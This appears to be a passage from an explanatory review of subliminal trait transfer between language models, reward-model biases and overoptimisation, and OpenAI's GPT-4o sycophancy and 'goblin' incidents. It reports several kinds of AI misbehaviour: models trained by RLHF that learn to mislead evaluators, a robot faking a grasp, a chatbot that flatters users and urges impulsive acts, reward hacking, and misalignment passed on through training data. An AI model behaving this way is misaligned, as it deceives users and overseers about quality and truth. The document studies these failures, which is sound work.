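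*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal state, for example by making it favour cats. The researchers found that telling the teacher to love cats works much like adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one by imitating the teacher's number lists. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the lists, almost nothing passed to the student. Removing the student's own vector eliminated over half of the acquired preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but perhaps not all.

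This account helps predict which traits students will acquire. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals with a Qwen model. For four of them, including rabbits and frogs, adding the vector directly didn't make the model favour the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports a different result for Gemma and Llama models. The student models learned a steering vector when the teacher had one, but not when the teacher had an instruction. They picked up the teacher's preference in both cases. The two research groups calculated their vectors differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

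Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between numbers and animals arises by chance from a model's weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The preference then passed 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. Noise should have weakened the effect if it relied on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. But chance may not explain all of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one, which suggests that related traits leave similar patterns in the data.

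The effect also depends heavily on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how complex a change it can make. In a Qwen model, the preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at higher ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

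Even with LoRA, the preference often appeared only in contexts similar to those in training. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time without it. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

Blank and colleagues likewise found no effect in three language models when they trained all the weights. They found none even with LoRA when they used plain gradient descent, the procedure in the theorem. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives the direction of a step but not its size, but they suggest that it only partly explains what happens in language models.

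The limits of this transfer are still uncertain. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time. Nief and colleagues point out that Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service. OpenAI doesn't disclose its method, so outsiders can't tell whether those results also depend on LoRA.

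### Tracing the trait back to the data

Since the trait isn't visible in the text, a filter might instead use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a chosen behaviour. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) compared how each piece of data changes the weights with the change that would make the model name the teacher's animal. Data that changed the weights in a similar direction got a high score. They tested three scoring methods on three models, with three animals for each model.

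The best method, EK-FAC, sometimes worked well. With Qwen2.5-3B and a preference for dogs, training on the highest-scoring 10% of tokens had as much effect as training on the full dataset. When the researchers trained only on the lowest-scoring lists, the student named dogs less often than the original model did. EK-FAC was much less effective for a preference for elephants.

Scoring whole lists usually worked less well than scoring individual tokens, perhaps because the few tokens that matter are spread over many lists. Whole-list scores were weak for Llama-3.2-1B and nearly useless for OLMo-3-7B, except with dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for when attribution works.

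Filtering out divergence tokens usually worked better, but finding them requires comparison teachers with other preferences. Attribution has a similar limitation, because it needed sample answers naming the target animal and a model that already favoured it. Even reliable attribution would therefore be better at removing a known trait than at discovering an unknown one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes another approach, which identifies the trait from changes in the student's weights without needing the training data.

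### How far the result reaches

Most experiments have used simple traits such as favourite animals, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* raises the further doubt that the student may have acquired the idea of owls without a preference for them. Blank and colleagues offer some evidence against this, since students that favour cats never name them as their least favourite animal. The misalignment results matter more for safety, but they come from fewer experiments.

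The evidence on transfer between different models is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports that normal-looking text passed positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City between model families, with some caveats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that such transfer is possible when prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Gisler and colleagues object that the text in the cross-model study still contained associations with the target after filtering. If so, part of the effect may be ordinary learning from subtle hints, which a better filter could in principle catch.

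Using text the teacher didn't write may not stop a trait from passing to the student if the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes students trained to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. They became misaligned even when the text was reference answers to maths problems, though somewhat less often than with the teacher's own answers. The reference answers were harmless and the teacher hadn't written them, so the trait must have come from the probabilities.

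Developers often use a model to write training data for itself or for another model with the same base, so the main condition for subliminal learning is common. The risk arises when an instruction or further training has changed the teacher, since a model has no new trait to pass on to an identical copy of itself. Cloud and colleagues raise the possibility of a teacher that has learned to exploit its rewards and then writes reasoning to train a student. In such cases, passing a content filter is weak evidence that the data are safe, and developers would also need to test the teacher and know which model wrote the data.

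These experiments don't show that ordinary synthetic data usually passes on harmful traits. In many of them, the teacher was instructed to think about its animal all the time, and the student trained only on that teacher's output. Real datasets usually mix many sources, which would probably weaken the effect. When a stronger model from another family writes the data, the strict form of subliminal learning mostly disappears, although the student can still pick up opinions and habits that are visible in the text.

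A trait may pass to a student model without any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden preference scores each one. The preference reached the student through the scores alone, but the researchers detected no transfer when the judge and student had different base models.

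## Learned reward models with systematic biases

Researchers deliberately gave the judge in the last experiment a preference, but ordinary reward models pick up unintended preferences from their training data. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those preferences, and a short formula gives the size of the increase.

### From comparisons to scores

Most preference data consists of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeller picks A over B:

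P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.5 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 62%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of −ln P(winner over loser) over all the comparisons.

The fit does not depend on why the labellers chose as they did. If labellers choosing between two equally good answers pick the one with a cheerful opening 62% of the time, the best-fitting scores give a cheerful opening a bonus of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. More data of the same kind would only confirm the bias, as with the second labeller in the first section.

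Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train the policy, π. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers y and equals zero when the two models are identical. Training then maximises

average r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point.

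### How a small bonus multiplies a habit

To find the policy that maximises this, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the best policy is π* itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis of biased rewards from this standard result.

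Now write the learned score as the true reward plus a bias b. The formula becomes

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(true reward/β) × exp(b/β).

Take a set of equally good answers, 1% of which have a cheerful opening. With b = 0.5 and β = 0.25, training multiplies the weight of those answers by e², or about 7.4. Their new share is

0.01 × 7.4 / (0.01 × 7.4 + 0.99) ≈ 6.9%.

Halving β raises the share to about 36%, and at β = 0.05 it exceeds 99%. A mild preference can almost eliminate the alternative, as with the plain and ornate styles in the section on retrained models.

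The bonus can also outweigh a loss of quality. If the cheerful answers are truly worse by 0.3, their odds against the others still rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.25), or 2.2. The penalty does little to prevent a narrow habit like this one, because raising the share of cheerful answers from 1% to 6.9% adds about 0.03 to the average score, while the penalty is only about 0.02.

A bias that applies equally to every answer to a prompt does no harm, because Z cancels it. The size of the other biases relative to β matters a great deal. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. (The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real runs may stop well short of it.)

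### A learned score rises while the true one falls

Measuring this in practice requires the true reward, which is expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs from the rest.

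They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and most of these runs used no KL penalty. With both methods, the learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

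With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − γ ln d).

The constants α and γ depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2γ), so a reward model with a smaller γ can be optimised further before reaching it. Larger reward models had a smaller γ. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

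Random error alone doesn't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the learned score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Picking answers with high learned scores then partly selects for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, a 2-point gain in the learned score still raises the gold score, though by only 1 point. For the gold score to fall, the reward model's errors must grow as the policy moves away from familiar answers. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model can learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than any the labellers saw.

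Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty acted much like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold standard was a reward model fitted to human judgements, with the same GPT-3 architecture as the models it was used to test. The experiment could therefore detect an error only where the gold model and the tested model disagreed. If both overrated long answers, the gold score would keep rising as answers got longer, and quality would start to fall before the gold score did. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the correlation between reward models and note that their set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

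*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, even though they train the policy on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a similar pattern as typical of training runs. The run looks healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while results on other tests peak and then decline.

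How much does more preference data help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each reward model could reach. Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain:

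gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the spread of the gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the logarithm, the peak rises very slowly as comparisons are added. If it were proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. With the smallest reward model, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation and ln M for 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

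Aouad and colleagues also added noise to the labels, so that 33.6% differed from the gold model's choice. The peak still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. But both versions of the labels came from the gold model, so the experiment did not test labellers who share a bias.

### Biases measured one feature at a time

A reward model may give long answers high scores because they contain more, not because it is biased towards length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They also rewrote the comparison answer, so that both versions would have any side effects of rewriting. They tested about 100 questions for each of five features and asked three people to judge each pair.

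On average, the four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time. They chose answers laid out as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists nearly as much, so disagreement on lists was only about 15%. A strong preference for a feature therefore can't be identified as an error without comparing it with what people want.

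Part of the cause lies in the training data. In a sample of the comparisons used to train these reward models, when only one of the two answers used jargon, labellers had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When jargon was isolated from other features, people tended not to favour it. The reward models had apparently learned to reward jargon itself from a slight imbalance that other qualities of the answers may explain.

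Reward models also favour a confident tone. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". All five reward models they tested significantly favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

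To measure bias towards agreement, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest, and then added a suggested answer from the user. The table shows how often the reward model favoured that suggestion.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
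| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The first column should be zero, since each model scored the correct option highest without the suggestion. Bharadwaj and colleagues found less of a problem with flattery in reward models, which chose flattering answers about as often as people did. But their study measured flattery in reply to opinions, which is partly a matter of taste, while the other measured agreement with wrong answers, which is an error. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose flattering answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

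Reward models' bias towards length has become less predictable. Fein and colleagues compared correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, with padded versions averaging 477. The older DeBERTa model was much more likely to score a correct solution above a wrong one when the correct one was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the bias, were less likely to do so, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

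Reward models also differ in their sensitivity to formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) sorted existing test pairs by whether the better answer had more or less of a feature. The reward model FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. It was right on 90.8% when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer. Another model, GRM, had almost no length gap. This method is weaker than rewriting one feature at a time, because pairs in which the better answer is shorter may be harder for other reasons.

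### Corrections and their side effects

Developers can try to remove a known bias by training the reward model further on new comparisons in which the losing answer has the unwanted feature. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the models had not overrated those two features and the extra training overcorrected.

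Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal activations instead of changing its training. They averaged the activations over padded answers and over concise ones, took the difference as the direction for length, and removed that component before the model computed a score. In the DeBERTa model, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a general benchmark. Similar edits for hedging reduced the penalty on uncertain answers in all five models, with little or no loss of average accuracy. The method failed for agreement with the user, because every version that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced something useful, such as agreement with right ones. Siding with the user is often correct, and the reward models apparently don't represent the good and bad cases separately enough for one such edit to remove only the bad ones.

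The simplest correction for length bias subtracts points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested such a penalty in a full reinforcement learning run, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. Neither the added confidence nor the drop in factual accuracy appeared in runs without the penalty, so the penalty seems to have caused both. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once length stops raising the reward, the policy moves towards whatever else the reward model overvalues.

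The result comes from one small policy and one reward model, with four random seeds per setting. The penalty was also large: even at the milder of the two settings, 100 extra tokens lowered the score by 4 points, and a 4-point lead on the Bradley–Terry scale corresponds to a 98% preference. A smaller penalty might do less damage. Still, the experiment shows that a correction can fix the feature it targets and leave the model worse overall.

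### How reliable the human judgements are

Reward models inherit errors from the people who supply the comparisons. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human judgements about which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. They scored every pair with eight highly ranked reward models and counted how many of the models agreed with each human label.

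| Reward models agreeing with the human label | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

The first two rows cover over 25% of the data. In the part about harmlessness, the share was 39%.

These figures measure disagreement and don't by themselves show whether the models or the human labels were wrong. If the eight models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, all eight would be wrong on about one pair in 400,000. They unanimously disagreed with the human label on 7.1% of pairs, so most of those disagreements must come from bad human labels or from errors the models share.

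Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. In the first row, the new annotators often overruled the original label, and the researchers attributed 64% of those reversals to plain mistakes. In one such pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original labeller preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. These results support the committee's judgments, at least where it is unanimous.

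In other cases, the committee's verdict is a poor guide to which label is correct. Many of the disputed pairs about harmlessness contained two bad replies, so neither choice was right. Other disputes were about taste, such as whether a reply should answer at once or ask a question first. The eight models were also chosen for their high scores on one benchmark, and reward models can share biases. All five that Fein and colleagues tested scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged one. A committee of those five would tend to disagree with a labeller who rewarded honest doubt, and a developer who trusted the committee would delete or reverse a good label.

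Yeh and colleagues concede that their committee may not match true human preferences, but they used it to clean the data. They reversed the labels that all eight models rejected and removed many pairs with two bad replies. A Llama model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons against one trained on the original data. However, GPT-4o judged those comparisons, and an AI judge may favor the same replies as the committee. The committee seems most useful for deciding which labels a person should recheck.

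### When the policy learns to convince the evaluator

Training can change labellers' error rates by changing the answers they judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. After reinforcement learning, the models' answers won more approval but weren't correct more often, and the evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones. The researchers used a standard procedure and didn't intend to train deceptive models, but convincing answers earned more reward.

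Suppose, for example, that half of a model's answers are right, and that evaluators accept 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 55%. After training, half the answers are still right, but evaluators now accept 50% of the wrong ones because they have become more plausible. Approval rises to 65% with no gain in correctness. Youden's J, the measure from the first section, falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the feedback has become less informative. An estimate of the evaluators' reliability made before training would now be out of date.

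Human feedback can reward the wrong behavior even when evaluators are careful. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it had grasped a ball, because the evaluators judged what they could see.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons and report how often it scores the better answer higher. This accuracy can stay high even when optimising against the reward model goes badly.

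In the earlier example, 1% of answers had a cheerful opening. If the trait is equally rare in test pairs, only about 2% of the pairs differ in it. A reward model that always chose the cheerful answer would be right in about half of those pairs, so the bias would lower its overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. Yet training could raise the trait's share from 1% to 6.9%, or to 36% with the smaller β. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

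Averages can also hide large changes that cancel out. Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing length correction to FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups pairs of answers by whether the better one has the fancier or the plainer style. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer was the fancier one, and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when it was the plainer one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, even though the correction had replaced a bias toward fancier answers with a bias toward plainer ones.

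The same researchers used several reward models to label training data for language models. One with 70 billion parameters scored 96.6% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the much smaller FsfairX scored 86.7%. A Llama model trained on the larger model's labels won 49.6% of its comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, and one trained on FsfairX's labels won 49.7%. With a Gemma model, the larger reward model's labels led to a higher win rate, 61.5% against 58.6%. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so these win rates may reflect its biases.

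Accuracy on held-out pairs has some value for judging reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out error withstood optimisation about equally well, but their models shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they probably made similar kinds of error. Comparing accuracy is less safe between reward models with different training histories, or between the same model before and after a correction.

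Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set. The outcome depends on how the reward model scores answers that the policy will produce only after optimisation, and the fixed set can't show that. They recommend optimising at least two starting models against the corrected reward model, by best-of-n sampling or by training, and then measuring correctness and changes in length, confidence and flattery. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

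## Two ChatGPT failures traced to reward signals

OpenAI has published its own accounts of two cases in which reward signals changed ChatGPT in ways the company didn't intend. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot flatter its users, and from November 2025 its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment for either case that changes one suspected cause at a time. The accounts are still useful because they concern a product with hundreds of millions of users, whereas most of the evidence so far comes from small experimental models.

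### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

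OpenAI builds updates like this one by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on answers. OpenAI's reinforcement learning already combined several other reward signals.

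OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI doesn't explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

OpenAI's shorter statement from 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of training, while the later account describes the reward based on them as an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way.

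### How harmless changes can add up

Several beneficial changes could together produce a bad model. Suppose the original reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three changes each cut that lead by 0.4 points. Suppose also that the starting model writes both kinds of answer equally often. With β = 0.1, the formula in the previous section gives these results.

| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Flattering answers after training |
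|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

Someone who tested each change separately would find flattery in about one answer in 400 and could reasonably approve all three. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes the effects add together, so it shows only that OpenAI's explanation is coherent.

There is little evidence that OpenAI's explanation is correct. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so the improvement that followed doesn't show which changes mattered. To test the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without it and compare the two. It has published no such comparison, and no figures for how often the model flattered people before or after the update. OpenAI says only that the clicks "likely" amplified the shift. It has also seen memory make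 sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

### What the checks counted

The update went through OpenAI's usual review before launch.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
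| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm caused by malicious users, plus questions about subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no problem |
| A/B test | Clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None existed in the launch process | Not done |

(OpenAI also has outsiders and staff attack some models to look for weaknesses, but it reserves this for frontier models and risky new products. It doesn't mention doing so here.)

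An A/B test gives the new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Training had rewarded thumbs-up clicks, which were also one of the measures in the A/B test. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, training makes flattery more common and the test then records the extra clicks as an improvement. The abuse filter in the first section had the same problem, since it looked best when the company tested it against labels from the labeller who had misread the dialect.

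The A/B test used new conversations, so it could have exposed a model that had only learned from accidental clicks. It was much less suited to exposing a preference shared by the test users and the users whose clicks had trained the model. Side-by-side choices and usage measure different things, but someone who enjoys being agreed with may well choose the agreeable answer and also use the model more.

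OpenAI had other reasons to look for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

That left the expert testers as the main source of contrary evidence. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to launch the update, which had good test results, even though a few testers had a bad feeling about it. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI relied on automated evaluations and A/B tests to overrule the people who had spent time with the model.

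The criticism is fair in hindsight, but it is harder to judge how much weight the testers' doubts deserved at the time, because OpenAI hasn't published how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let personality problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also plans to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Satisfaction still measures what users like, so this will help only to the extent that users tire of flattery.

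### Do people click on flattery?

OpenAI's explanation depends on users preferring agreeable answers, at least slightly. OpenAI writes that user feedback can "sometimes" favour such answers, but does not give a measurement.

The studies in the previous section offer only partial support. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no strong general preference for flattery, but their sample was too small to distinguish a 55% preference from a 50% one, and training can amplify even a slight preference. The participants were also judging replies written to other people, whereas a ChatGPT user who is told that their own business plan is brilliant has more reason to enjoy the praise.

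The models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues won approval by giving convincing answers, and an answer can convince people without flattering them.

The A/B test is also evidence, since people liked a version that OpenAI soon judged too sycophantic. They may have liked something else about it, such as the fresher data. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that many users complained once the update reached everyone. A person can enjoy one flattering reply but object after finding that every reply is like that, and a click on a single reply records only the enjoyment. This would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback, but the people who complained may not have been the ones who clicked.

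OpenAI's explanation is probably right in outline, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the clicks.

### Goblins

After the update failed, OpenAI promised to let users choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. The second case centres on Nerdy, one of the personalities it later offered.

The main source is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, so OpenAI examined its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't alarmed. It doesn't report how common the words were before, so the absolute increases may have been small.

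ChatGPT's references to goblins became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. It described ovens as "filthy little goblins" to users quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). Gizmodo reported that some users complained the word turned up in "almost every conversation".

OpenAI then sorted the mentions by personality. The system prompt for the Nerdy personality specified an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

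PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives further numbers from OpenAI's chart. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

OpenAI points out that mentions of goblins should have been spread more evenly if the models had just picked up an internet trend. But the concentration alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language will produce more mentions of odd creatures without any extra training. The growth from one version to the next is better evidence, provided the prompt stayed the same.

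### Comparing answers to the same task

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word, so that OpenAI could check whether any reward signal scored the two groups differently. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

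The 76.2% figure counts datasets. It doesn't measure how much goblins raised an answer's score, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of the difference in scores.

OpenAI hasn't published the number of datasets either, which affects how convincing the result is. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, it would favour them in about half the datasets by chance. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. A result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur by chance in about one in 75 audits. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance. But OpenAI was looking through its reward signals for one that stood out, and the more signals it checked, the more likely it was to find one by chance.

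Comparing answers to the same task sensibly prevents questions about fantasy novels from distorting the result, but it doesn't control for style. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and this reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but the reward may have favoured playful answers in general, whether or not they mentioned creatures. Rewriting the same answers with and without the creature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and other features, would distinguish between these explanations.

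The word becomes more common in either case, but the difference matters more for the repair. If the reward favors the whole style, another verbal tic could appear after removing mentions of goblins.

It isn't clear where the scores came from. Mother Jones describes human evaluators ranking the answers, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model produced the Nerdy reward.

Northeastern Global News (2026) treats the case as reward hacking. The term fits loosely. OpenAI optimised a reward it had chosen and got a result it didn't want, but nobody has shown that the answers mentioning goblins were otherwise worse.

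### From a rewarded style to reused text

OpenAI describes the spread of the habit as a loop with five steps.

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as "goblin".
3. The tic appears more often in rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses rollouts in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy example answers.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

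Reinforcement learning can produce the third step without any score for the word itself. Suppose "goblin" appears in 2% of playful answers and 0.1% of plain ones, and training raises the share of playful answers under the Nerdy prompt from 10% to 80%. The share of Nerdy answers that mention a goblin then rises from 0.29% to 1.62% because more of the answers are playful.

Next, suppose developers take a tenth of the answers in a fine-tuning set from those rollouts, and the other nine-tenths mention goblins 0.1% of the time. About 0.25% of the whole set then mentions goblins. A model that learns this frequency without connecting it to the Nerdy prompt will mention goblins in ordinary answers two and a half times as often as if the whole set had a 0.1% rate. If that model generates training examples for its successor, the successor starts from the higher rate.

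The fourth step matters because it can separate an answer from the reason someone rewarded it. The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a saved answer may be reused without that prompt. Fine-tuning treats every word in the answer as correct, including the mention of a goblin.

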